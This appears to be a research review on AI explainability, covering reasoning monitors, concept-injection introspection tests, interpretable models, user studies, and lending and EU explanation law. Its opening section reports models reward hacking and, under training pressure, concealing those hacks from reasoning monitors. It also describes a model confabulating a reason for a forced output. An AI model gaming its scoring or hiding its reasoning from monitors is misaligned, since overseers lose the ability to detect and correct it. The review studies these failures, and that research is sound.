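If someone wants to know why the model chose C, and it would have chosen B without the hint, an account that leaves out the hint is still incomplete, however good its argument is. But an incomplete account can still help a monitor detect misbehavior. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues had one language model read the reasoning of another, OpenAI's o3-mini, during programming tasks to detect reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in how its work is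 scored. Reading the reasoning could be far more effective than watching only the model's actions and outputs, even when the reader was GPT-4o, a weaker model.

### A penalty that reached the reasoning by accident

Monitoring of this kind depends on training that doesn't reward or penalize what the model writes in its reasoning. If training penalizes a model for writing about shortcuts, the model can avoid the penalty by taking fewer shortcuts or by writing about them less. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning.

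Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run that was not part of any production model. During training, the frequency of hacking-related terms fell by 61%, while signs of reward hacking in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

The 61% drop in hacking-related terms may overstate how much harder it became for a monitor to catch hacks. If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. Unmentioned hacks then rose from about 11 to 46, but mentioned ones fell only from about 89 to 80. Much of the drop in terms must then have come from the model writing less about each hack, or less about hacks it considered and didn't carry out. A monitor that needs only one mention would still have had a chance to catch most hacks, though it would have missed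 about four times as many as before.

*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes a passage of the report that also describes a comparable run without this pressure on the reasoning. In that run, the model mentioned hacking at a roughly constant rate throughout. The comparison suggests that the silence was an effect of the pressure rather than of training in general, though two runs are not many. Google gives the episode as an example of why it doesn't penalize what its models write in their reasoning.

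A model's stated reasoning may be unfaithful even if training doesn't reward or penalize that reasoning directly. Young cites a study by Yanda Chen and colleagues in which models rewarded only for outcomes learned to exploit hints but mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

### Concepts planted in the activations

The experiments so far don't establish whether a model can report on its activations. To test this, researchers need to know what the activations contain, so they add a known concept to them. Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, recorded a Claude model's activations on prompts such as "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average activations for other words. Lindsey then injected the concept of bread by adding the resulting vector to the residual stream while asking the model whether it detected an injected thought.

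A trial counted as a success only if the model reported the injection before its own output could reveal the concept, and also named the concept. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. It gave no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection, though the true rate could still be as high as about 3%. The injections didn't make the model answer yes more often to unrelated questions, so a general tendency to agree can't explain the result. But Lindsey had told the model about the injections in the prompt. When the prompt asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, just 2 of 50 trials suggested introspection.

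*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) extends the experiment to open-weight models, mainly Google's Gemma 3 with 27 billion parameters:

| Model | Detects an injection | False alarms | Detects and names the concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, before chat training | about 40% | 42.3% | not given |
| Gemma 3, after chat training | 10.8% | 0% | 4.6% |
| The same, with refusal suppressed | 63.8% | 7.3% | 24.1% |

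Before chat training, the model claimed to detect injections about as often when there were none as when there were some, so its claims were not evidence of an injection. In OLMo, a model whose developers publish every stage of training, the ability to detect injections appeared when training began to contrast better answers with worse ones. Removing the activation direction associated with refusals made Gemma much more sensitive to injections, perhaps because chat training also teaches models to deny having internal states.

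Even a false-alarm rate of 7.3% would be a problem outside the laboratory. About 90% of the more sensitive model's reports would be correct if half of all conversations contained an injection, but about 92% would be false alarms if only one in 100 did. Another change, adding a single trained vector to the model, raised detection of new concepts by 75 percentage points without increasing false alarms. *Training Introspective Behavior* (2025) found that training also helped a 7-billion-parameter model name an injected concept it had not seen in training.

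The circuit behind Gemma's reports gives some reason to take them seriously. Features in the layers soon after the injection respond to the disturbance and suppress later features that would otherwise make the model answer no. The model names the concept through largely separate mechanisms in later layers. Naming it is less impressive, because adding a "bread" vector makes the word "bread" more likely anyway.

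Detecting a planted concept is also very different from explaining an answer. In another experiment, Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 what word a sentence brought to mind, but forced it to reply with an unrelated word, "bread". When asked whether it had meant to say that, the model said it was an accident. When Lindsey injected the concept of bread into the activations before the reply, the model claimed that it had meant to say the word, and invented a reason why bread had come to mind.

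## Models trained to be readable

Claude Opus 4.1's made-up reason for having written "bread" was separate from the computation it described. Feature scores and circuit diagrams are also separate from the computation they describe, so they too can be wrong. Researchers can avoid this problem by training a model that people can read directly, but that model may be less accurate, and parts of it may still be unreadable.

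### A model as its own explanation

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, makes the best-known argument for using readable models in areas such as medicine and criminal justice. An explanation that agreed completely with an opaque model would be equivalent to it and could replace it. Any other explanation is wrong in some cases, and the people affected can't tell whether theirs is one of them.

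Even an explanation that matches nearly all of a model's predictions can identify the wrong features. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a linear model to the scores, found that race mattered even after allowing for age and criminal history, and alleged that the scores depended on race. But COMPAS seems to be nonlinear. If a linear model can't capture how the score depends on age, some of age's effect can appear as an effect of race, because the two are correlated.

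This argument is an objection to explanations that replace the whole model. A narrower claim can be completely correct without replacing the model. For example, Izza and colleagues proved that petal length alone determines the class of one flower.

Rudin also calls the trade-off between accuracy and readability a myth, at least for data with meaningful features. One piece of evidence is a three-rule model that predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. On data from one Florida county, its error rates were similar to those of COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. In a project on failures in New York's electrical grid, algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%, and finding and correcting problems in the data brought larger gains. In a 2018 credit-scoring contest that asked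 for black boxes with explanations, a readable model did just as well.

The COMPAS comparison is weaker than it looks, because COMPAS wasn't produced by machine learning and, according to Rudin, might be readable if its owner published it. The other two cases are more relevant, but Rudin worked on both. Rudin argues more generally that finite data usually allow many different models of nearly equal accuracy, and that a large enough collection of them probably includes a readable one. This is a reason to look for a readable model, but it doesn't guarantee finding one. Rudin accepted that some applications might need a black box but had not yet encountered a high-stakes one that did.

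Readable models are harder to build for images, because a short rule about pixels would be useless. Rudin describes networks that compare parts of a photograph with parts of training images, such as the head of a clay-coloured sparrow, and add up the similarities. They were about as accurate as the networks they were built from. The final sum is easy to read, but a deep network still computes the similarities.

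### Readable formulas and correlated inputs

A short formula can describe a model correctly and still mislead its reader about the world. Suppose the size of a loan, $s$, and its monthly repayment, $r$, are always equal in a lender's data when measured in suitable units. The formulas $2s$, $s + r$ and $5s - 3r$ then fit risk equally well, but someone who saw only the third might conclude that high repayments make a loan safer. The choice of formula also affects decisions, since the three give risks of 4, 3 and 7 for a new applicant with $s = 2$ and $r = 1$.

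Rudin acknowledges that correlated features can lead to very different linear models with the same performance, and counts this as an advantage, since an expert can choose the most sensible one. That works only if the expert sees the alternatives, because a reader can't tell from a single formula that another would have fitted equally well.

### One curve per feature

Readable models don't have to be as simple as three rules. An explainable boosting machine, or EBM, predicts with a sum of curves:

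$$F(x) = \beta_0 + \sum_k f_k(x_k)$$

where $\beta_0$ is a constant and $f_k$ is the curve for feature $k$. Training resembles ordinary gradient boosting, except that each tree may test only one feature. The algorithm takes the features in turn, with one tree for age, the next for income and so on, and goes through them all again and again. Adding up all the age trees gives a single step-shaped curve, which shows exactly what the model adds to its score at every age.

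Nobody can combine the trees of an ordinary boosted ensemble this way, because a tree that tests income and then debts makes the effect of one depend on the other. An EBM gives up that flexibility. If all four combinations of A and B are equally likely in the two-input model from earlier sections, the best sum of separate curves starts at 0.75. It adds 0.25 when A is 1 and subtracts 0.25 when A is 0, then adds 0.5 when B is 1 and subtracts 0.5 when B is 0.

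| A | B | Correct output | Best sum of two curves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |

The sum is off by 0.5 every time because it can't represent that B matters only when A is 0. EBMs can include terms for selected pairs of features, and a reader can view each term as a heatmap. One such term, for A and B, would remove the error in this example.

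The curves also avoid some problems with feature scores. In a model without pair terms, a feature's interventional SHAP score is the height of its curve at the feature's current value minus the curve's average over the baseline cases. The curve therefore contains all the information in the score, and it also shows how the model's output would change if that value changed.

### Accuracy on tabular data

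Salvadé and Hillel (2026), in *ParamBoost*, compared several models of this kind on 11 datasets. Their own method, ParamBoost, also boosts one feature at a time but can fit smooth curves instead of steps. The neural additive model learns each curve with a small network. These are some of the errors on new data, as mean squared error in the first three rows and cross-entropy in the last two:

| Data | Linear or logistic model | Neural additive model | EBM without pair terms | ParamBoost |
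|---|---|---|---|---|
| House prices | 22.0 | 19.1 | 13.7 | 13.7 |
| Strength of concrete | 112.9 | 52.2 | 28.2 | 27.8 |
| Output of a power plant | 21.0 | 20.8 | 13.4 | 15.9 |
| Diabetes | 0.416 | 0.387 | 0.379 | 0.380 |
| Type of forest | 0.951 | 0.613 | 0.599 | 0.579 |

Boosted models had the lowest or joint lowest error on all 11 datasets, so among models built from one curve per feature, boosting still leads neural networks. Choosing a linear model for the sake of readability sacrifices a lot of accuracy. But the comparison includes no ordinary boosted ensemble or random forest, so it can't show how much accuracy is lost by requiring a readable model, or whether tree ensembles still lead on tabular data in general. Switching off the EBM's pair terms may also have made it perform worse than it would in normal use.

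The researchers measured how much making the curves more sensible worsened the model's predictions. On data about how Londoners travel, they required smooth curves and, among other things, ruled out any in which a longer journey makes a means of transport more attractive. Cross-entropy rose only from 0.6734 to 0.6757. A modeller can impose such a rule only after deciding what the curve should look like, and making that decision is also the best defence against the misleading formulas described above.

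Even when the curves are exact, there can be too many to read. One of the datasets uses 561 measurements from a smartphone to recognize six activities, so a model with one curve for each measurement and activity has 3,366 curves.

### Transformers with few connections

A language model can't be a sum of curves, one for each word, because the meaning of a word depends on the others. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI tried to make the network itself simpler. They trained small transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. They gradually kept fewer weights until, in the sparsest models, only about one in 1,000 was left. A neuron with few connections can't easily spread a concept over many other neurons, so the training discourages superposition.

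They then took 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a string, and searched for the smallest circuit that could do each task with the rest of the model fixed at its average activations. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary, dense models with the same prediction error on code. The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another indicates whether it is single or double. An attention head uses the first neuron's output to find the mark and copies the second's to the end of the string, where it determines the closing mark.

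The best evidence that the researchers understood a circuit comes from a task about nested lists. The model seemed to measure nesting depth by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text. If so, a very long list should dilute the signal and make the model close a nested list with one bracket instead of two. Very long lists did cause this error, even with the whole network intact, and they also caused it in dense models of similar ability.

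Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of equal capability, partly because graphics processors are built to multiply full blocks of numbers. They don't expect sparse models ever to be as efficient as dense ones. At a fixed total size, making a model sparser shrinks its circuits but worsens its predictions. Larger models improve this trade-off, though Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

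The circuits are still an incomplete account of how the model works. The researchers interpreted three of them by hand, which took about a day each. Removing a circuit badly damages performance on its task, so its parts matter. But the circuits don't fully pass a stricter test, which replaces activations outside the circuit with their values on random other texts instead of their averages. Some nodes also respond to other things when the model runs on ordinary code.

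Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, studied single weights without first choosing a task. They removed a weight, recorded where in a text the predictions changed, and had a language model write a short rule describing those places. To test the rule, they restored the weight only where the rule applied. The rule passed if this recovered at least three quarters of the lost performance and restoring the weight everywhere else recovered at most a quarter.

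On ten samples of new text, 15% of the nonzero weights sampled from one of OpenAI's sparse models passed reliably, as did 9.6% in another sparse model. The rates were 1.5% in a dense version of the second model and 0.4% in Pythia-70m, an ordinary small model. Sparse training helps, but most of the nonzero weights still have no short description that works. Some have so little effect that there may be nothing to describe. About a quarter of the weights with the largest effects in the sparse models passed.

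### Naming concepts during training

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, leave most of the network as it is and add a readable step near the end. The researchers, at the company Guide Labs, start from a definition of faithfulness with two conditions. The first is agreement, which means that an explanation's scores must predict what happens when somebody changes the thing they describe. If $\hat\Delta$ is the predicted change in a token's score and $\Delta$ is the actual change, then

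$$\lvert \Delta - \hat\Delta \rvert \le \xi$$

for some chosen tolerance $\xi$. The second is validity, which means that the change must be of a kind the model met in training. Tests that delete words from a review usually fail this condition.

Steerling-8B learned to fill in hidden tokens, so hidden tokens appeared in its training inputs and can serve as the baseline for Integrated Gradients. This solves only part of the problem, because the method also runs the model on blends of the hidden-token vector and the real word's vector, which never occurred in training.

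For concepts, the researchers built a library of over 33,000, from broad topics to tones of voice, and an automatic annotator labelled the training text with them. Just before the output, the model splits its final activation vector into three parts:

$$h = \hat{k} + \hat{u} + \varepsilon$$

Here $\hat{k}$ is a weighted sum of one vector for each named concept, $\hat{u}$ is a similar sum over about three times as many unnamed concepts that the model learns on its own, and $\varepsilon$ is the remainder. Because the output layer is linear, each concept's contribution to a token's score can be computed exactly. Besides the usual prediction error, training penalizes wrong concept labels, poor reconstruction by the unnamed concepts, and overlap between the named and unnamed parts.

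The researchers' own tests show why validity matters. Adding a concept's vector to the activations should steer the text towards that concept. After the main training run, this often made the text worse, and about a third of the concepts did not become active at any steering strength. The researchers associate this failure with rarer concepts. They concluded that the model had not been trained on such additions, so they included some in a later stage of training. In a matched pair of short runs, this raised the quality of steered text from 0.99 to 1.14 out of 2, but the presence of the concept only from 1.21 to 1.24.

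### What the concepts cost

To measure how the concept step affects performance, Madsen and colleagues trained small models with and without it, using varying amounts of computing power. They report that the step lowers performance by a small, fixed offset that does not grow with computing power. The step makes up about 89% of a model with 10 million parameters but only 4% of one with 8 billion, so the overhead plausibly shrinks as models get larger.

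The fitted curves are too uncertain to support many further conclusions. For standard next-token models, adding the concept step lowers the estimated limit of the prediction error from 1.86 to 1.19, with an interval from about 0.5 to 1.6. Taken literally, these estimates imply that readable models would eventually predict better, but the researchers suspect that the fixed concept library handicaps the smallest models and so makes later improvement look steeper.

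Steerling's researchers didn't train an 8-billion-parameter version without concepts, so the effect of the concepts on performance at that size is unknown. Steerling-8B averaged 51.6% on seven benchmarks, while six open models of similar size, trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power, averaged between 48.2% and 67.3%. After training to follow instructions, it scored 33.6% on another set of benchmarks, compared with 54.7% for LLaDA, which also generates text by filling in hidden tokens. These gaps can't be explained by readability alone, because the researchers attribute some of Steerling's early weaknesses to hiding too many tokens in training and using too little mathematics and code. Later training only partly made up for those weaknesses.

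### How much the concepts carry

The three parts of Steerling's vector add up by definition, since $\varepsilon$ is whatever the concepts miss. This would be true even if the concepts were meaningless, so the important quantity is the size of $\varepsilon$. The researchers report that concepts account for 87.6% of the output after the second stage of training. Dropping $\varepsilon$ would have forced this to 100%, but it hurt performance too much.

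The 87.6% includes the unnamed concepts, so it doesn't show how much of the output a person could read. It also adds up the sizes of contributions, ignoring their signs. If the named concepts add 5 to a token's score, the unnamed ones subtract 5 and the leftover adds 1, the concepts make up 10/11, or 91%, of the total, although they cancel out and the final score of 1 equals the leftover.

The concepts' names can also be misleading. Madsen and colleagues point out that a concept called "sports" may also carry information about gender. Its contribution would still be numerically exact. A language model used as a judge rated how well concepts' names matched the words those concepts promote, and the average score was 3.77 out of 5.

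Only the last step of Steerling is readable. Ordinary transformer layers decide which concepts are active, and the researchers say they don't claim to make the entire model understandable. Like the bird classifier, Steerling puts a readable sum on top of a deep network. That is probably why it is so much more efficient than a weight-sparse transformer, in which researchers try to make the whole computation readable and have so far succeeded for a few small tasks. An EBM with a modest number of features has no such hidden layers, but nobody has found a comparable kind of model for language.

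## Experiments with users, and cases from lending and medicine

People may misunderstand a model even when they can read every term in it, and reading it may not help them use its predictions better. Experiments with users measure how well people predict a model's output, notice its errors, and make decisions with its help. An explanation can improve one of these and worsen another.

### Guessing the price and missing the mistake

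Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested all three in four experiments with 3,800 people. In the first, 1,250 people estimated New York apartment prices, and most had help from a linear model. The model used either two features or eight, and people saw either its formula or only its predictions. Its predictions for ordinary apartments were the same in every group, so differences in behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

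People who saw the two-feature formula were the best at guessing what the model would predict. They also said they were slightly more confident in the model, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, than people who saw only the predictions of the eight-feature model. But they followed the model's predictions no more closely. Having a model made people's estimates of ordinary prices more accurate, though on average they would have done better by copying its predictions.

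One test apartment had a single bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, however few bedrooms there were, so the two extra bathrooms raised its estimate by $700,000. People who could see that figure in the formula corrected the estimate less than people who couldn't. The later experiments varied the conditions:

| Experiment | Participants | Conditions | Effect of seeing the formula on correcting the error |
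|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | New York prices | Worse |
| 2 | 750 | Prices cut to a tenth | Worse |
| 3 | 1,000 | People guessed the price before seeing the model | No significant difference |
| 4 | 800 | No warning about unusual apartments | Worse |
| 4 | | Warning that the apartment was unusual | No significant difference |

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the numbers in the formula distracted people from the odd mix of rooms. The fourth experiment fits this explanation, since a one-line warning removed the difference. The group that saw all eight coefficients had the most to read, and did worst at guessing the model's predictions and at estimating prices in the first two experiments. The participants were members of the public using one linear model for one task, so professionals might do better.

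### Data scientists who trusted the plots

Professionals did not do much better. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) watched 11 data scientists look for problems in a model that predicted whether people earned over $50,000. Some used plots of an additive model, which has one curve per feature, and the others used SHAP plots of a boosted tree ensemble. The researchers had built in six common problems. For example, they replaced the ages of 10% of the high earners with 38, the average age, which made the predictions jump at that age.

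Only four of the 11 questioned the jump. One participant wrote that 38 seemed to have the largest positive influence on income, admitted not knowing why, and concluded that it made sense. Participants noticed an average of 2.5 of the six problems, even though any expression of confusion or suspicion counted as noticing. They rated their confidence in understanding the plots at 5.6 out of 7.

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists and showed about half of them plots with the labels rearranged so that the least important features appeared most important. These participants were less confident that the model was reasonable, but they were about as willing to deploy it as people who saw the correct plots, and no more likely to voice suspicions. Across all groups, about two thirds rated the model as more ready to deploy than not. Survey participants couldn't explore the data themselves,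 which may have made problems harder to find.

People who saw the additive model's plots answered more questions correctly and found the task less demanding than people who saw SHAP plots. The two groups saw different models as well as different plots, because computing SHAP scores for the additive model would have taken too long. The result still favours models that people can read directly, at least over this way of presenting SHAP scores.

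### What an explanation adds to the advice

Many experiments compare decisions made with explained AI advice to decisions made with no advice at all. Such a comparison can make explanations look useful when the improvement came from the advice. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, separated the two by pooling 33 studies from 27 articles, all of them on tasks with right and wrong answers. The effects below are differences in average accuracy divided by the standard deviation:

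| Explained AI advice compared with | Effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| The same kind of advice without explanations | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |
| The same, only studies with a low risk of bias | 0.05 | −0.04 to 0.14 |
| The same, only studies with a high risk of bias | 0.28 | 0.11 to 0.45 |

If people's accuracy has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, giving them a model's advice with an explanation raises their accuracy by about five points, and the explanation accounts for less than one of those points. Even that may be an overestimate, because the weaker studies reported larger effects. The effects of feature scores, examples and counterfactuals (small changes that would alter the output) did not differ significantly.

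Explanations can help a good deal in some tasks even when their average effect is near zero. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalyses two earlier experiments and finds that in one, three kinds of explanation reliably improved people's ability to detect deceptive texts. In the other, people judged whether a text was positive or negative, and explanations made little difference because they contained almost nothing that people couldn't work out from the text. The paper suggests running a pilot without explanations first, to find out what people are missing.

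Haag could not test whether faithful explanations helped more than unfaithful ones, because most of the studies did not report how valid their explanations were. The small average effect is therefore weak evidence about how much a faithful explanation could help.

### How explanations can protect wrong answers

Explanations help people catch a model's errors only if they are less convincing when the output is wrong. If they are equally convincing either way, people will accept more outputs, both right and wrong.

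Suppose an AI answers 100 yes/no questions and gets 80 right. Without explanations, a user accepts 70 of the 80 right answers and 10 of the 20 wrong ones. With explanations, the user accepts 76 right answers and 16 wrong ones. Overruling a wrong yes/no answer gives the right one, so the user is correct 80 times either way (70 right answers accepted plus 10 wrong ones overruled, then 76 plus 4). An experiment that measured only accuracy would find no effect, although the user now accepts 16 of the AI's errors instead of 10. This could be serious if the AI makes the same error about the same kind of patient every time.

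Experiments have found this pattern in some settings. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) describes a stock-trading study in which people relied too much on a wrong but confident AI, especially when the explanation gave similar examples rather than features or rules. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (2026), a review, includes 11 studies of whether clinicians' trust matched the AI's competence. Three found over-reliance or related biases, particularly when explanations were very reassuring or clinicians were short of time.

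The same review also describes a study with the opposite result. Its researchers varied whether the AI's recommendations were correct, and clinicians who saw explanations were better overall at accepting the correct ones and rejecting the others. Unless an experiment includes planted errors, or at least reports results separately for right and wrong advice, it can't show whether people became more discerning or just more trusting.

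### Choosing the reasons for refusing a loan

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require American lenders to state the "principal reasons" for refusing an applicant, whether or not those reasons help anyone. The official interpretation says the reasons must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", which in effect requires them to be faithful. Lenders don't have to say how or why a factor counted against the applicant, and the interpretation doesn't prescribe a method for choosing the reasons.

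Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed a method based on SHAP scores, and the bank later applied for a patent on it. Shanklin and colleagues, whose work on conflicting measures of faithfulness came up earlier, use it as their main case. It has four steps:

1. Group related features into factors that an applicant would understand, such as credit history.
2. Choose a reference profile that the model would approve.
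3. Divide the difference between the applicant's score and the reference's score among the factors, using interventional SHAP scores with the reference as the only baseline.
4. Report the factors with the largest shares.

The score is the log-odds of default, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the predicted probability that the applicant won't repay. Grouping related features should also reduce rank swaps between correlated features when the lender retrains the model.

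The choice of reference can change the reasons. Suppose debts and a short credit history add these amounts to the log-odds of three people:

| | Debts | Credit history | Main reason for refusing the applicant |
|---|---|---|---|
| The applicant | 3 | 2 | |
| Someone who only just qualifies | 2.5 | 0.5 | Credit history (1.5 against 0.5) |
| Someone with a very good profile | 0.5 | 0.25 | Debts (2.5 against 1.75) |

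Shanklin and colleagues argue that the law supports using a reference near the cut-off. A notice explains why the lender refused the applicant rather than approving them, and it should help people see where they fell short. The official interpretation gives two example methods, one of which also compares the applicant with people at or slightly above the passing score. The bank's method allows such a reference, but its published example uses a favourable profile, at the 75th percentile of each feature.

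The argument shows that the law supports using a reference near the cut-off, but it doesn't show that the law requires one, because the interpretation's other example compares the applicant with the average of all applicants.

The law gives less guidance on factors that interact. In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and heavy use of available credit add 4 to the log-odds, but only when they occur together:

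| Factor | Share under the bank's method | Improvement from correcting it alone |
|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| Heavy use of available credit | 2 | 4 |
| Missed payments | 3 | 3 |
| Recent credit inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |

A notice with two reasons would list missed payments and inquiries, but correcting either of the other two factors would help the applicant more. If the lender had the wrong figure for credit use, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

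Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone can overlook both causes of a penalty. Suppose instead that the penalty of 4 applies if either factor is bad, and both are. Correcting only one would leave the penalty in place, so both would score zero, whereas the bank's method would still give each a share of 2. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that dividing up joint effects is defensible, but that a lender would have to explain why the result should determine which reasons an applicant sees. Regulation B doesn't settle the question, because it requires lenders to give the principal reasons but doesn't define how to divide a joint effect.

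The duty remains in force, despite recent changes to the rules around it. In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the American regulator, said the duty applied in full to decisions made with complex algorithms. It withdrew that guidance in 2025, along with much else, but the guidance only explained a duty that comes from the statute and the regulation.

The regulation also changed when the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) took effect on 21 July 2026. According to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026), the new rule removes the "effects test", under which a lending rule could count as discrimination because of its results. It also narrows the ban on discouraging applicants and restricts special-purpose credit programmes. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows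 Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) cautions that courts may not accept the regulator's reading of the law. Shanklin and colleagues note that the new rule does not change the duty to give reasons or the ban on treating applicants differently because of a protected characteristic.

### X-ray networks and the doctors who use AI

In medicine, the best-known success of explanations is the study by DeGrave, Janizek and Lee of networks meant to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. The saliency maps were most useful for suggesting what to test. They only raised the suspicion that the networks relied on the laterality markers, and swapping the markers confirmed that they affected the predictions. Marker style differed between the sources of the images, which showed that the markers were a shortcut and not a sign of disease. Tests on images from other hospitals measured how much such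 shortcuts hurt the networks' performance, but would not have identified the markers without the maps and the swap.

*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026) describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% without AI, 87.7% when they saw the AI's predictions, and 88.5% when they also saw saliency maps. The increase from adding saliency maps was not statistically significant.

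*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025) reported that the average accuracy of 76 dermatologists, counting sensitivity and specificity equally, rose from 79.9% with AI predictions alone to 82.7% with explanations added. Accuracy improved for 34 of them, fell for 20 and stayed the same for 22.

The most recent large experiment tested explanations written by a language model. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 cases each. One group worked without AI, and the others got output from GPT-4 in one of three formats:

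| Format | GPT-4's diagnosis was right | Radiologists' accuracy compared with no AI | Radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis with a wrong explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis, with little or no explanation | 75% | +5.0 points (not significant) | 30.6% |
| Five ranked diagnoses, each with a short reason | 65% (first choice) | +2.5 points (not significant) | 80.0% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | +12.2 points | 30.4% |

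Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning did 7.2 points better than those who saw a bare diagnosis, with an interval from 0.3 to 14.2. Some of this may have come from better advice, because GPT-4 got one more of the 20 cases right when it wrote out its steps. The step-by-step format still had an advantage in a statistical model that allowed for correct and incorrect advice. But the advantage was not significant in the cases where the advice was right in all three formats or wrong in all three. Spitzer and colleagues point out that this comparison leaves out cases in which AI help made a larger difference.

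In the last column of the table, radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about as often with the step-by-step reasoning as without it. This doesn't support the paper's conclusion that the reasoning helped them identify and correct the model's errors. They followed wrong diagnoses more often with the ranked lists. The lists resemble the way doctors normally reason, which may have made them more persuasive, but this format also had more wrong first choices to follow.

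The reasoning didn't have to be faithful to GPT-4's computation to be useful. A radiologist can check a medical argument against the scan and benefit from it even if the model reached its diagnosis in some other way. The experiment is therefore evidence that written reasoning can help an expert, but a hospital can't learn from it what made the model choose a diagnosis.

### The right to an explanation in Europe

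The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people affected by automated decisions to "meaningful information about the logic involved". An Austrian court found that the credit-assessment company Dun & Bradstreet had failed to give a customer this information. A second court had to decide what the company must do to comply, and referred the question to the Court of Justice of the European Union as case C-203/22.

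Under the ECJ ruling of 27 February 2025, people can demand an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data to reach a result such as a credit profile, as quoted in datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring*. The explanation must also be concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible. "Actually applied" seems to rule out a plausible story that doesn't match the model, and "intelligible" seems to rule out a printout of its weights. The quoted passage gives no method for meeting both requirements for a model with hundreds of trees.

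This part of the GDPR covers decisions made entirely by machine. Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86* explains that Article 86 of the EU's AI Act also covers decisions that a person makes based on an AI system's output. It applies to significant decisions based on certain high-risk systems, including those that assess creditworthiness. The affected person can ask whoever uses the system for a clear and meaningful explanation of its role and of the main elements of the decision. The explanation need not describe the model's internal computation.

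This right under Article 86 appears to have applied since 2 August 2026, as originally scheduled. In July 2026 an amendment, the Digital Omnibus, postponed many duties for high-risk systems. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III now apply to systems of this kind from 2 December 2027. But Article 86 is in Chapter IX, and *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) confirms that provisions the amendment did not postpone kept the August date.

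However, the right applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying systems as high-risk are in a postponed section, so a lender could argue that it owes no explanation under Article 86 until December 2027. The GDPR right already applies to fully automated decisions, but it could change. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) reports that separate proposals to amend the GDPR were still under negotiation after the AI amendment passed.

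### Single cases and controlled comparisons

Cases can reveal problems that nobody planned to test. No experimenter planted the laterality markers in the X-rays. An experiment with users might have found that saliency maps made radiologists more confident without revealing that the networks had learned the wrong thing. The lending case shows that a method can divide an applicant's score exactly as intended and still leave out the factor the applicant most needs to check, a problem that an accuracy score would miss.

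But a case study has no control group, so we can't tell whether DeGrave and colleagues, who found the markers with the help of saliency maps, would have found them as quickly by inspecting the images from the two sources. Researchers also seldom publish cases in which the maps revealed nothing useful, so the published cases can't show how often explanations help.

Random assignment answers that question for the people and tasks in an experiment. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues used it to find that showing people a formula could make them worse at correcting an error, which would have been hard to guess from a single case. But experimental settings are simpler than real ones. Their participants were paid $2.50 or less to price a dozen apartments, and the radiologists in the GPT-4 experiment had no patients waiting. Haag notes that studies of accuracy also leave out how long decisions take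 and what people learn about a tool over time.

Lenders could randomly assign refused applicants to notices that choose reasons in different ways, then compare how many in each group correct an error in their records or later qualify for credit. Regulation B already allows more than one method of choosing reasons, so such a trial seems possible without changing the law.
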